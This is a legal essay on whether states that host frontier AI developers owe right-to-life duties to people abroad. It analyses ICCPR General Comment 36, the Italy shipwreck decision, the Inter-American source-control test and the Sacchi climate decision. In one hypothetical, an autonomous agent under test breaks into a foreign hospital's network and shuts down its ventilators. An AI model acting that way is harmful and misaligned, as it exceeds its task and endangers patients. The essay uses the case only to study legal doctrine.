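# Extraterritorial Human Rights Duties and the Right to Life as Grounds Against Foreign AI Risk

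## The claim and the law it draws on

In human rights treaties, states promise to treat people in certain ways. These promises mostly concern people inside the state's own borders, such as prisoners or hospital patients. But states also affect people abroad, and over the past half-century courts and expert bodies have had to decide what states owe them. The early cases were about soldiers and police operating abroad. Later ones have dealt with drone strikes, mass surveillance, pollution and climate change. Lawyers call these duties extraterritorial, and their reach is still disputed.

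In the AI version of the argument, people in one country claim that another state has breached their right to life by letting companies in its territory build systems that may kill them. The state where the dangerous work takes place is the source state, and a state whose population faces the danger is an affected state. The systems are frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, including those their developers have not yet released.

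AI raises the question because of where the work happens. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier AI, so two governments hold most of the power to license the work, inspect it or stop it. The possible harm has no such address. If a model gives a terrorist group real help with a pathogen, the outbreak can begin in any country with an airport, and a software agent that breaks into a hospital's network need not run in the same country as the hospital. A person in Lima or Nairobi carries part of the risk without a vote in either source state. Older dangerous industries export risk too, but a chemical plant on a river mainly threatens the people downstream, and anyone can find them on a map before the accident. (The United States is a party to the main UN treaty on the subject. China has signed it but not ratified it.)

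### The five steps

To turn this grievance into a legal claim, the claimants must complete five steps, and they lose if they fail at any one.

1. Jurisdiction. The claimants must show that the source state owed them anything at all. Human rights treaties do not make every state answerable to every person on earth. There has to be a link between the state and the person, and "jurisdiction" is the treaties' word for that link.
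2. Sufficient risk. The danger to life must have been foreseeable enough, and serious enough, that the state had to respond to it.
3. Failure of care. The state must have done less than it should have. The usual standard is due diligence: the state must take the care that the risk calls for, but it does not guarantee the result. A government that regulated sensibly and was unlucky has not breached it.
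4. Causation. The state's failure must connect to the harm or the danger. Between a missing regulation and a death abroad there stands at least a company, and often a user or an autonomous agent as well.
5. A forum. Some court or committee must have the power to hear these people's complaint against this state.

These steps are in logical order, but a lawyer with a real client would probably start with the fifth, since without a forum there is nobody to persuade about the other four. A state can still owe a duty when no tribunal can hear a complaint about it, and that duty has some use. In *General Comment No. 31* (2004), the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the UN treaty on civil and political rights, takes the view that every party has a legal interest in every other party's performance. On this view, a government that calls on another to comply is pursuing a legitimate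 community interest, not committing an unfriendly act. So an affected state could raise the matter diplomatically even where its citizens have no forum for a complaint.

The steps also overlap. On the widest view of jurisdiction, the foreseeability of the harm helps to create the link between state and victim, so part of the second step has to come before the first is complete.

### Respecting life and protecting it

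The treaty at the centre of the argument is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), or ICCPR, in force since 1976. Its Article 6 recognises an "inherent right to life" in every human being, requires that the law protect it, and forbids arbitrary killing. States may suspend some ICCPR rights in a public emergency, but not this one. Under Article 2 they also undertake to give an effective remedy to anyone whose rights they violate. The monitoring body is the Human Rights Committee, eighteen experts whom the member states elect but who sit in a personal capacity. (The Human Rights Council, with which people often confuse it, consists of states.)

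A state that joins the ICCPR takes on two duties concerning life. The duty to respect life forbids the state from taking life arbitrarily, as when police needlessly shoot an unarmed man. The duty to protect life requires it to take reasonable measures against threats from others. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, its 2018 interpretation of Article 6, gives private hospitals, transport companies and security firms as examples of businesses that a state must therefore supervise.

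The AI claim rests almost entirely on the duty to protect, because the developer is normally a private company and the ICCPR does not bind private companies. The UN Human Rights Committee says the covenant's obligations have no "direct horizontal effect", so one private party cannot rely on them against another. The claim is therefore against the government, for what it allowed or failed to prevent. The duty to respect life would be relevant only if the government built or used the system itself.

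The UN Human Rights Committee limits the duty to protect to reasonably foreseeable threats and to reasonable measures that do not burden the state disproportionately. A source state would surely argue that the burden is disproportionate, given how much money and military advantage its government may see in AI. That argument would not settle the matter, because the Committee also rejects political and economic considerations as an excuse for failing to give effect to ICCPR rights. The two positions are in slight tension. Perhaps the best way to reconcile them is to let the burden affect which measures are reasonable, but not whether the state must take any.

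The UN Human Rights Committee considers that a state may violate Article 6 by failing to deal with a life-threatening situation, even if nobody dies. This helps the claimants a good deal, because otherwise people who fear a catastrophe would have no grounds for a complaint until it happened.

### Why jurisdiction comes first

In ordinary legal English, jurisdiction is a court's power to hear a case. Human rights lawyers also use the word for the link that must exist between a state and a person before the state owes that person any human rights duties. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which the Court's registry prepared and which does not bind the judges, calls jurisdiction in this sense a "threshold criterion". Without it, the state cannot be held responsible under the Convention.

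The treaty texts only modestly support claims by people abroad. States that join the European Convention promise to secure its rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction". According to the European Court of Human Rights, the drafters dropped an earlier phrase, "residing in their territories", because it might exclude people who were present in a country without legally residing there. That explanation doesn't suggest that they were thinking of people who had never been to the country. Under the ICCPR, a state owes its duties to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". If "and" carries its usual meaning, a claimant must satisfy both conditions, and every claim from abroad fails. The UN Human Rights Committee reads the phrase as covering anyone who meets either condition, and it treats anyone within a state's "power or effective control" as subject to that state's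 jurisdiction, wherever that person is.

Jurisdiction determines whether a state had a duty, not whether it broke that duty. In Mozer v. the Republic of Moldova and Russia (2016), a man complained of his detention in Transdniestria, a breakaway region of Moldova that survives on Russian support. According to the European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Extra-territorial jurisdiction of States Parties to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2018), both states had jurisdiction. Moldova had jurisdiction because the region is legally its territory, but it had not violated the man's rights because it had made serious legal and diplomatic efforts on his behalf. Russia was responsible for the violations. A finding that a state hosting AI developers had jurisdiction over foreigners would therefore require the state to show what it had done to protect their rights, but would not by itself establish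 a violation.

Outside a state's own borders there are two grounds for jurisdiction that hardly anyone disputes.

The first is control of territory. After Turkey's army occupied northern Cyprus, a woman named Loizidou could no longer reach her property there. The Court held in 1995 that a state's responsibility can extend to an area abroad that it effectively controls through military action, lawful or not. Turkey controlled the area, so it owed Convention duties to people in it.

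The other ground for jurisdiction is control of a person. In February 1999 Kenyan officials handed Abdullah Öcalan, the Kurdish militant leader, to Turkish officials, who arrested him aboard an aircraft at Nairobi airport. The Court held that he was within Turkish jurisdiction from the moment Turkish officials had control of him, although Turkey controlled no part of Kenya.

Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia, a case about Russia's conduct in Ukraine that the Court decided in July 2025, showed how settled these grounds are. Mondaq's *The Strasbourg Court Opines on Russian Actions in Ukraine* reports that all 26 intervening states started from the same two grounds and accepted that jurisdiction abroad is exceptional. They disagreed over whether to go further. Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog on the Court's work, reports that France and the United Kingdom wanted the Convention to apply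 only once Russia had territorial control or physical custody. The opposing argument was that firing across a border is itself a form of control over the people it hits. The United Kingdom worried that a broader rule would open battlefield decisions to unlimited scrutiny.

Whether a state has jurisdiction over people it fires missiles at was open to argument, and jurisdiction is plainly harder to establish when the state only hosts a software company. Suppose a woman in an affected state dies in an outbreak that an AI model from the source state helped to start. The source state's army does not control her town and its police do not have her in custody, so neither accepted ground places her within its jurisdiction, and her family's claim fails at the first step.

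The source state does control the company. It can write the company's safety rules, send inspectors and close the data centre. But the accepted grounds for jurisdiction depend on the state's control over the victim or the land she lives on, and control over the source of the danger does not count. Two wider tests would change this. The Human Rights Committee's impact test, in General Comment 36, extends jurisdiction to people abroad when a state's activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. The Inter-American Court's source-control test, in Advisory Opinion OC-23/17, bases jurisdiction on effective control over the activity that causes the harm.

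Goodman, Heyns and Shany, in *Human Rights, Deprivation of Life and National Security*, give the case for the first of these. Christof Heyns and Yuval Shany, then both members of the Committee, said in an interview that General Comment 36 keeps both accepted grounds and adds further situations. In their view, this closes gaps in protection without imposing unreasonable or unforeseen obligations on states. Frontier AI makes the claim about obligations somewhat harder to defend, because a drone strike endangers a few people near the target, whereas a state that hosts a global industry might have obligations to nearly everyone.

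### What each kind of document is worth

The sources in this field differ a great deal in legal force, and advocates do not always advertise the difference.

A judgment binds the states that are parties to the case. When it announced its ruling against Russia, the European Court of Human Rights (2025) noted that judgments of the Grand Chamber, its most senior bench, are final, and that the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, supervises how the losing state carries them out. Supervision does not guarantee compliance, and the Council of Europe had expelled Russia three years before that ruling. The Court generally follows its own reasoning in later cases, so other governments treat a judgment as a good guide to how the Court would rule in a case against them.

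The UN Human Rights Committee can also decide individual complaints against states that have accepted the Optional Protocol, a separate treaty. It calls its decisions "views". The Committee's *General Comment No. 33* (2009) concedes that the Committee is not, as such, a judicial body, but it describes the views as an "authoritative determination" and argues that states must use whatever means they have to give effect to them. This is the Committee's account of its own authority, and the document also records that some states have rejected views in whole or in part and that most have no legislation for receiving them into domestic law. When the Committee finds a violation, it asks the state to report within 180 days on what it has done, and a special rapporteur follows up. On a cautious reading, a state must engage with a view in good faith and give reasons if it disagrees, but nobody can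 compel it to comply.

A general comment is further from any actual dispute, since it involves no complainant and no accused state. In it, the Committee sets out how it reads a provision for all parties to the treaty. IDPC's *UN Human Rights Committee publishes new general comment* (2018) reproduces a UN announcement in which Shany, who chaired the Committee when it adopted General Comment 36 and had been its rapporteur for the text, called the comment a "rich and authoritative statement" of states' obligations. But no state voted on it, and a government that disagrees can say that the Committee has misread the treaty.

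Even within a general comment, some provisions carry more legal weight than others. Goodman and colleagues discuss the charge that the UN Human Rights Committee had presented non-binding standards as treaty law. Heyns and Shany answered that the Committee used "must" and "shall" for binding standards and "should" for softer ones, though they admitted there were grey areas where the law may be evolving. This distinction helps in assessing the AI claim. Under the Committee's text, states "must" take measures about corporate activities on their territory that foreseeably endanger life abroad. In a sentence about the environment, the text adds only that they "should" pay due regard to the precautionary approach, the idea that scientific uncertainty does not justify inaction against serious harm.

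An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a question from a state or an international organisation. There is no defendant, so the court orders nobody to do anything, and the opinion does not bind as a judgment does. It still shows how the same judges are likely to rule in a real case, which gives states under that court's authority a strong reason to take it seriously. For other states, it is an argument that other courts may or may not find convincing.

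The two wider tests come from a general comment and an advisory opinion, neither of which is binding. The European Court, which issues binding judgments, has stayed closer to the two older grounds. The tests most favourable to a claimant from abroad are therefore the ones a source state can most easily decline to follow.

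## The Human Rights Committee's test of direct and foreseeable impact

The family of the woman who died in the outbreak could not complete the first step on either of the accepted grounds, because the source state controlled neither her nor her town. In the UN system, they could instead rely on the impact test. The Human Rights Committee set out this test in two paragraphs of General Comment 36, which are not entirely consistent.

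### Paragraphs 63 and 22

In paragraph 63, the UN Human Rights Committee says a state's jurisdiction covers everyone on its territory and everyone "over whose enjoyment of the right to life" it has power or effective control. This includes people outside any territory the state controls if its "military or other activities" affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way.

The unusual word here is "enjoyment". In General Comment 31, the Committee had referred to people within a state's power or effective control. The obvious example is a prisoner, whose guards decide when he eats, who visits him and whether he sees a doctor, so the state controls nearly all his rights. A state that flies an armed drone over a farmer in another country has little control over the farmer himself, since it can't arrest or tax him. But it can kill him, so it has a great deal of control over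 his enjoyment of the right to life.

So a state can have jurisdiction over a person for one purpose only. The foreign state must not kill the farmer arbitrarily, but presumably it doesn't owe him a fair trial in a boundary dispute with his neighbour. The Committee has extended states' duties to more people, but states owe each new person only a narrow duty.

Paragraph 22 concerns the state as a regulator, and anyone bringing an AI claim would quote it first. States must take "appropriate legislative and other measures" so that activities on their territory are consistent with Article 6, if those activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life of people abroad. The Committee expressly includes the activities of companies based there. A footnote cites Yassin v. Canada, a 2017 decision about companies' conduct abroad. The activity need only take place "in whole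 or in part" on the state's territory. This fits AI well because a developer may train a model in one country and run it on servers in another for a user in a third, and each of those states hosts part of the activity.

But paragraph 63 refers to a state's own activities, and a private company's training run is not obviously one of them, even if the state could have stopped it. The Committee probably meant paragraphs 22 and 63 to be read together, since a footnote to the relevant sentence of paragraph 63 points back to paragraph 22. A source state's lawyers could still argue that their government's duty to regulate its companies benefits people abroad without bringing them under its jurisdiction. Under the Optional Protocol, the Committee can hear complaints only from individuals who are subject to the jurisdiction of the state they complain about. If the lawyers were right, the state would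 have the duty, but those people could not complain to the Committee about a breach.

### How the wording changed

In July 2017, as the Committee was finishing its first reading of the draft, the passage was in paragraph 62 and its wording was looser. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 3401st meeting* (2017), the rapporteur, Yuval Shany, presented a version that covered people abroad whom a state's activities affected in a "[direct,] significant and foreseeable manner". Square brackets in a draft usually mark words the drafters have not agreed on, so the Committee had apparently not decided whether the effect had to be direct.

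Another member, Sarah Cleveland, was worried about the sentence before it. The draft referred to people subject to a state's jurisdiction, "over whose enjoyment of the right to life" it had control, and she feared that the second phrase might be read as an additional test. Claimants would then have to establish jurisdiction in the old sense first, which would make the new test useless to them. Shany proposed putting "i.e." between the phrases, and the final text uses "that is" there. Control over a person's enjoyment of the right to life is therefore a form of jurisdiction, and claimants who show it do not have to establish jurisdiction in any other way.

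A footnote in the draft cited the Committee's 2014 observations on the United States as authority for the phrase about direct, significant and foreseeable effects. Christof Heyns, who later explained the general comment together with Shany, noticed that the observations did not contain those words. Shany conceded this, said the phrase appeared elsewhere only in another paragraph of the same draft, and promised a cross-reference. The final footnote includes the cross-reference but still cites the 2014 observations.

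In the text it adopted in the autumn of 2018, the Committee removed the brackets around "direct", deleted "significant" and changed "foreseeable" to "reasonably foreseeable". It also required an effect on a person's right to life, where the draft had required only an effect on the person. Perhaps this made "significant" unnecessary, since a threat to life is serious by nature. Keeping "direct" and dropping "significant" was bad for AI claimants, because they could easily show that a pandemic is significant but would struggle to show that the effect is direct. The word "reasonably" could help either side. A government can argue that nobody could have predicted the harm without hindsight, but it can't excuse itself by saying that it never thought about the matter.

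In their interview with Goodman, Heyns and Shany presented the test as a continuation of earlier practice. They said the Committee had already taken this approach to American drone strikes in 2014, and to foreign surveillance programmes in its reviews of the United States in 2014 and the United Kingdom in 2015. They also thought it consistent with General Comment 31, which in their account treats jurisdiction as the application of governmental power. Their account is compatible with the history of the footnote if the Committee was applying the idea before it had settled on a wording. The surveillance reviews are in one respect a closer precedent for AI than the drone strikes, because a state can intercept foreigners' messages from a building on its own territory. But they concerned governments' own conduct and were not about deaths. The United States and some other governments reject the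 whole approach.

### Munaf v. Romania

The Committee also had an older line of decisions, on deportation and extradition, about harm that someone else inflicts. A state that hands a man over to a country that tortures him may be responsible even though the torturers are another state's officials.

Munaf v. Romania (2009) tested the limits of this standard. Kidnappers in Iraq had seized three Romanian journalists and their guide, Mohammed Munaf. A multinational force freed all four in May 2005, and they went to the Romanian embassy in Baghdad. Munaf left the embassy with American officers. The next day he was under arrest on suspicion of helping the kidnappers. An Iraqi court later sentenced him to death, though a higher court annulled the sentence. He complained that Romania had let him go without asking what would happen to him. Romania replied that he had left voluntarily and had never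 been within its jurisdiction, and that nobody at the embassy could have foreseen an Iraqi prosecution. His lawyers pointed out that Romania had opened its own criminal case against him five days before the rescue.

When the UN Human Rights Committee declared the Munaf complaint admissible, it recalled that a state that removes a person from its jurisdiction may in principle be responsible for what another state does to them, if a violation is the "necessary and foreseeable consequence" of the removal. The Committee later restated this principle in the shipwreck case against Italy, citing Munaf. In that version, a state may be responsible if it is a link in the causal chain that makes a violation elsewhere possible and the *risk* of the violation was a necessary and foreseeable consequence, judged by what the state knew at the time.

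The difference between the two versions matters greatly for claims about AI. Hardly any particular death is a necessary consequence of letting a company train a model, so the first version would defeat nearly every claim. It is much easier to argue that some risk of death necessarily follows, at least once a government knows that the model can help make a pathogen. The reference to knowledge also puts a government that has read alarming test results in a worse position than one that has not.

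Still, the deportation cases only partly help the claimants. In those cases the victim starts out under the state's control, and the dispute is over how far the state remains responsible for him after he leaves. Munaf had at least been inside a Romanian embassy. Most of the people whom a frontier model might endanger have had no such contact with the source state, so a claimant must establish the initial link to that state in another way.

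### The shipwreck of October 2013

*Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2021), the UN Human Rights Committee's decision in A.S. and others v. Italy, concerns a fishing boat that was sinking on 11 October 2013, 113 km south of the Italian island of Lampedusa and 218 km from Malta. The boat carried more than 400 people, most of them Syrian refugees, and gunmen on another vessel had fired at it a few hours after it left Libya. According to the complainants, a man on board rang the Italian emergency number at about 11 a.m., but the rescue centre in Rome recorded its first call at 12.26 p.m. The boat was in the zone where Malta coordinates rescues, so Rome passed the case to Malta at 1 p.m., and Malta confirmed in writing at 2.35 p.m. that it would take charge.

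An Italian navy ship, the Libra, was about an hour away, and Malta asked for it more than once. The complainants said that, according to intercepted phone calls, the ship had orders to move further off so that the Maltese would not see it and perhaps leave the rescue to the Italians. Italy did not clearly refute this. The Libra received orders to go to the wreck at 5.07 p.m., after the boat had capsized, and arrived at about six. More than 200 people died, an estimated 60 of them children.

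Four people who had lost relatives complained against both countries. Italy answered that the wreck was outside its waters and rescue zone, and that Malta had accepted responsibility.

The Committee found that the people on the boat were within Italy's jurisdiction because a "special relationship of dependency" had arisen between them and Italy. It relied on the facts that they had contacted Rome first, the Libra was close by, and the Rome centre had remained involved. It also relied on Italy's duties under the law of the sea to respond to distress calls and to cooperate with other states' rescues. Italy's decisions had therefore directly affected these people in a way that was "reasonably foreseeable in light of the relevant legal obligations". Malta also had jurisdiction over them.

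On the merits, the Committee found that Italy had not shown due diligence. Italy had not clearly explained its slow response or the delay in sending the Libra, and it had not shown that it checked whether Malta had the boat's exact position. The Committee found a violation of Article 6, and a further violation because the criminal investigation was still unfinished seven years later. It called for a prompt and independent investigation and full reparation.

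The Border Violence Monitoring Network's *Case of A.S. et al* reports that the Committee accepted Malta's jurisdiction in the complaint against it, because Malta had formally taken over the rescue and the boat was in its zone. But the Committee found the complaint inadmissible because the complainants had not first used the remedies available in Malta. It therefore did not rule on the merits of the complaint against Malta, which had the main responsibility for the rescue, although it found against the state with the supporting role.

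Commentators disagree about what the decision against Italy established. The Irish Centre for Human Rights' *Operationalising General Comment No. 36 and the Impact Model of Jurisdiction* (2021) reads it as the Committee applying its impact test. Opinio Juris' *Rescue at sea and the establishment of jurisdiction* (2021) defends the result on more traditional grounds. It argues that the passengers' fate depended on what a state did after being alerted, and that this amounts to effective control. *Rethinking Jurisdiction in International Human Rights Law in Rescue Operations at Sea* (2022) presents the two decisions as steps towards a right to be rescued at sea, a reading that would limit them to cases at sea.

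An AI claimant would prefer the Irish Centre's reading, but would still have to explain how its case compares with Italy's. Italy knew about a particular boat, had spoken to the people on it, and was under treaty duties written for this kind of emergency. The nearest AI equivalent might be a government that learns from a developer or a foreign ministry that a specific model is helping somebody attack hospitals in a specific country, and does nothing for a week. A general fear that frontier models may one day kill people somewhere is much further from Italy's situation. The claimant would also need to find an equivalent of the maritime rescue law that bound Italy.

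### The dissents

Five of the fifteen participating members thought that Italy had no jurisdiction, including Shany and Heyns, the two who had explained the impact test in public.

Together with Photini Pazartzis, they distinguished between a state that *could* bring people under its control and one that has done so. In their view, only actual control creates jurisdiction, and Italy did not have it until the Libra took over coordination at the scene at 6.30 p.m., more than an hour after the boat capsized. They allowed that Italy might have failed critically, but held that a failure to act, even a culpable one, does not give a state control over the people it fails. They were also concerned about the system of rescue zones, which exists so that one state is clearly in charge. They said the majority's approach might be suitable where no state is responsible for an area.

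Read literally, this is bad for AI claimants, who never come under the source state's actual control. It is also hard to reconcile with the sentence in paragraph 63 about people affected from a distance, which Shany had steered through the Committee. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish cases by where the danger began. In the shipwreck case it began outside Italy, and the complaint was that Italy didn't intervene. Paragraph 22 covers dangerous activity in territory the state already controls, so the state's power over that activity is actual, not merely potential. This distinction seems to be a claimant's best answer, though the dissenters did not draw it themselves.

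Andreas Zimmermann, who dissented separately, had no doubt that Italy had broken the law of the sea, but he denied that this made the passengers subject to its jurisdiction. He also warned that if contact and closeness create human rights duties, states may avoid taking on rescue obligations, and ships may keep their distance from boats in trouble. The same could happen with AI, because a government that runs a testing institute and reads developers' safety reports has much more of a "relationship" with the danger than one that has never looked. Paragraph 22 weakens this incentive somewhat, because it bases the duty on where the activity takes place, and a state can't avoid that by remaining ignorant.

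Zimmermann also complained that the Committee had not said whether two responsible states would each be liable for only their own part of the harm or for all of it. Frontier AI developers are based in more than one country, so that question would come up quickly.

David Moore, the fifth dissenter, thought there were strong arguments that the ICCPR protects only people who are both within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. He did not need to decide the point, since he would have limited Italy's jurisdiction to its own rescue zone at most. Hélène Tigroudja, a member of the majority, supported the result but wrote that the Committee had confused the existence of a jurisdictional link with the content of Italy's duties. She found the complainants' argument from Munaf more convincing. Under that argument, Italy's negligence would have been a link in the causal chain that led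 to the deaths, and the Committee would not have needed to find a special relationship. This route would be much better for AI claimants, who could hardly establish such a relationship.

### The African Court's version

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights has adopted paragraph 22 almost word for word and applied it to Article 4 of the African Charter, which protects life. The Court's version requires states to ensure that activities on their territory are compatible with Article 4. This duty covers all acts with a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life of people abroad. Like the UN Committee, the Court includes the acts of companies based in the state.

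The passage seems to come from the 2023 judgment of the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights in *Ligue Ivoirienne des Droits de l'Homme and Others v. Côte d'Ivoire*. The case concerned toxic waste from the Probo Koala, a ship chartered by the oil trader Trafigura. The waste ended up at several sites around Abidjan, and seventeen people died from the gas.

If so, the Committee's formula now appears in a binding judgment, which helps claimants, though less than it first appears. The victims were in Côte d'Ivoire and were complaining about Côte d'Ivoire, so the Court did not need the sentence about people abroad to decide the case. Even on these facts, one judge thought the claim against the state was weak. Tchikaya (2023), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Blaise Tchikaya*, questioned the link between the state and the damage, and discussed Trafigura's responsibility separately. That doubt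 will be stronger for a claim about software and a death on another continent, because in this case the company's waste and the victims were in the same city.

### What "direct" could mean for AI

General Comment 36 does not define "direct". The narrowest meaning would be that nothing comes between the activity and the death, as when a missile hits a house. But much depends on which activity one starts from. In paragraph 22, the company's activity must have the direct impact, while the government's failure to regulate is a separate element, the breach. On this reading, the causal chain begins with the developer, so the developer does not come between the state and the victim, and only later events can make the impact indirect.

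The shipwreck decision suggests that later events need not defeat a claim. The Committee held that Italy's decisions had directly affected the people on board, even though gunmen had damaged the boat and Malta's rescuers were in charge.

Suppose a developer is testing an autonomous agent on its own servers, and the agent breaks into a foreign hospital's network and shuts down the ventilators. This is about as direct as harm from AI can be, because nobody outside the company has made any choice. If the company objects that it never told the agent to attack a hospital, it is disputing foreseeability, not directness.

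If a terrorist uses the model to make a pathogen, the terrorist's own criminal decision comes between the developer and the deaths. The Munaf approach would allow for this, since the Iraqi court that sentenced Munaf also made its own decision, and the question would be what the government knew about the risk. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a firm in another country removes the safeguards before the terrorist obtains the model, the chain is longer still and the impact could hardly be called direct.

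Perhaps "direct" is best read as requiring a traceable path from a particular activity to a particular danger, even if other actors contribute along the way. The hospital case would then qualify, and the first pathogen case might. A source state would object that this reading makes "direct" mean almost the same as "foreseeable", even though the Committee had "direct" in brackets in 2017 and chose to keep it. The objection is good, and the shipwreck decision does not really answer it, because the Committee covered both directness and foreseeability in a single sentence.

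Paragraph 66 of the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 requires states to take all necessary measures against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including measures to prevent non-state actors from acquiring them, in accordance with the states' international obligations. A claimant could argue that a state breaches this duty by licensing a model that gives real help with a biological weapon, however many people stand between the developer and the outbreak. But paragraph 66 contains no rule of its own about victims abroad. To complain to the Committee, the family of someone killed abroad would still have to show that the victim was within the source state's jurisdiction, and paragraph 63 requires a "direct" impact on the victim's right to life for that.

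## The Inter-American Court's test of control over the source of harm

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, the main regional human rights treaty in Latin America. Its test of control over the source of harm does not require a "direct" impact, which would help the family of the woman who died in the outbreak. But the judges were answering a question about pollution, and the family would have to persuade a court that the test also covers software.

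### Colombia's question

In March 2016 Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for an advisory opinion on large construction projects in the Caribbean. According to the Court's opinion, *The Environment and Human Rights* (2017, cited as OC-23/17), Colombia feared that sediment and extra shipping would ruin the sea for people who live from it, including the inhabitants of its own San Andrés archipelago. Maria Banda, who was counsel in the proceedings, suggests in ASIL's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights’ Advisory Opinion on the Environment* that Colombia was worried about its neighbours' projects, such as Nicaragua's plans for an inter-oceanic canal and offshore drilling. She thinks Colombia probably also wanted to know what claims its own offshore activities might expose it to.

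Colombia proposed that a person abroad would be within a state's jurisdiction only if four conditions were all met. The person had to be in an area protected by an environmental treaty. The treaty had to give its members limited powers and duties in that area (functional jurisdiction). Those duties had to include preventing pollution. Environmental damage attributable to the state, or the risk of it, had to violate or threaten the person's rights. Colombia had in mind the Cartagena Convention, which covers the Caribbean Sea and the Gulf of Mexico.

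The Court rejected Colombia's rule and adopted a much wider one. *A New Extraterritorial Jurisdictional Link Recognised by the IACtHR*, a commentary on the opinion, notes that Argentina and some other participants had warned against broadening the existing case law.

### The reasoning in paragraphs 72 to 104

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights started from the text of the American Convention, which requires states to ensure its rights to "all persons subject to their jurisdiction". An earlier draft had covered people "in their territory and subject to their jurisdiction", which is almost the wording of the ICCPR, but the conference that adopted the treaty deleted the reference to territory. The Court concluded that the drafters had widened the Convention's protection. The argument over the word "and" that makes claims under the ICCPR harder therefore doesn't arise. The deletion shows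 that people don't have to be in a state's territory to be protected, but not how far jurisdiction extends outside the territory.

The Court then reviewed situations where other bodies had found jurisdiction abroad. Most involved soldiers or security forces, and the Court noted that Colombia was asking about a different kind of situation. It held that jurisdiction abroad is exceptional, and that courts should interpret it restrictively and must justify it on the facts of each case. It also restated the familiar ground of authority or effective control over a person. Up to this point, the opinion was consistent with a cautious reading of European human rights law.

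The Court then addressed Colombia's protected areas, holding that a person does not come within a state's jurisdiction merely by being in an area covered by an environmental treaty. States create these areas to control pollution, without giving up sovereignty or establishing a shared human rights jurisdiction. The Cartagena Convention itself provides that it does not prejudice its members' claims about maritime jurisdiction. By the same reasoning, a state that joined a future AI safety treaty would not automatically bring the other members' populations within its jurisdiction.

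Paragraphs 95 to 103, on cross-border harm, matter most for AI. The Court borrowed the rule that a state must not let its territory be used to damage other states, which appears in decisions of the International Court of Justice, the Stockholm and Rio declarations on the environment, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Inter-American Court turned this duty between states into a duty towards people. When cross-border damage affects Convention rights, the victims are within the source state's jurisdiction if there is a causal link between the act in its territory and the violation of their rights.

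The Court reasoned that the source state has effective control over the activities and "is in a position to prevent them" from causing harm abroad. It added that not every negative impact makes the state responsible. It also said that the duty applies whether or not the harmful activity is lawful. This helps AI claimants, because training a frontier model is normally legal and a source state might otherwise argue that it had no reason to interfere.

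The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also reasoned that parties to a treaty should not prevent each other from fulfilling it, so activities in one state should not leave another unable to secure the rights of its own people. If a factory in one country poisons a river that flows into another, the downstream government cannot protect its citizens. Most governments are in that position with frontier AI, because they can neither inspect the models nor order changes to them. But the argument applies only between parties to the same treaty, and the United States has signed but not ratified the American Convention.

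### What changed in "effective control"

In her ASIL article, Banda says the Court "essentially redefined" effective control by looking at the state's control over the harmful domestic activity instead of over a person or territory. She points out that the older case law, with some exceptions, would have excluded claims about cross-border pollution.

According to *A New Extraterritorial Jurisdictional Link Recognised by the IACtHR*, control over the source of harm is a third ground for jurisdiction and arguably the broadest so far. The paper argues that a state would still not owe duties to everyone it happened to affect, anywhere in the world, because it would be responsible only for failing to take due care within its own territory when it knew of the risk and was able to act. This should reassure a government worried about losing cases, but it does less for one worried about how many people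 it owes duties to, because the Court bases jurisdiction on control and causation and considers due care only afterwards.

The same commentary criticises the Court for not saying how serious the violation must be, which Convention rights the new ground covers, or how close the causal link has to be. For a claim about deaths from AI, the undefined causal link matters far more than the other two omissions, since death is serious enough and the right to life is covered on any view. It is also hard to see how a court could interpret an exception restrictively when its only limit is an undefined causal link.

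The Inter-American Court of Human Rights was not quite consistent about when jurisdiction begins. In paragraph 101 and again in its conclusions, it wrote that people come within the source state's jurisdiction when damage "occurs", but in paragraph 102 it included "potential victims". If damage has to come first, people who fear an AI catastrophe have no claim until it happens, and the state owes no particular person a duty to prevent it. The Court can hardly have intended that, so the reference to potential victims is probably the better guide, though a source state would still cite the other two passages.

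In a booklet about OC-23/17, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights calls its advisory opinions a "mandatory reference" for states checking their laws and conduct against the Convention. Most governments would not accept so strong a claim about an opinion issued without a defendant, but the court making it would also decide an actual case.

### Sixteen children and five states

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the Convention on the Rights of the Child, soon applied the test well beyond the Americas. Its *Decision adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2021) deals with a complaint by sixteen children from twelve countries, including Chiara Sacchi from Argentina and Greta Thunberg from Sweden. They claimed that Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey had violated their rights to life, health and culture by failing to prevent climate change.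 Only four were nationals of any of these states, and none was Turkish.

The harm they described was already happening. Deborah Adegbile, who lived in Lagos, said she caught malaria several times a year and regularly went to hospital with asthma that heat-related pollution made worse. Others described wildfire smoke, dengue and drought. Argentina accepted that a state can owe duties to people abroad, and quoted OC-23/17. But it objected that nobody had shown how its conduct caused extreme heat in France, a fire in Tunisia or rising seas in the Marshall Islands.

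The children's committee considered the earlier decisions on jurisdiction abroad, including the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 and its decision on the shipwreck. It thought they arose from very different facts and chose the Inter-American test instead. It found that Argentina had effective control over its emissions because it could regulate the activities that produced them and enforce those regulations. On this reasoning, almost any functioning government controls the industry in its territory, so the control requirement will exclude few claims about emissions or AI.

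The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child also required, for jurisdiction, that the state could reasonably have foreseen the harm when it acted or failed to act. Argentina met that condition because it had known about climate change for decades and had signed the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement. The fact that every other country also had emissions did not excuse Argentina, because the committee held that collective causation does not relieve a state of its individual responsibility.

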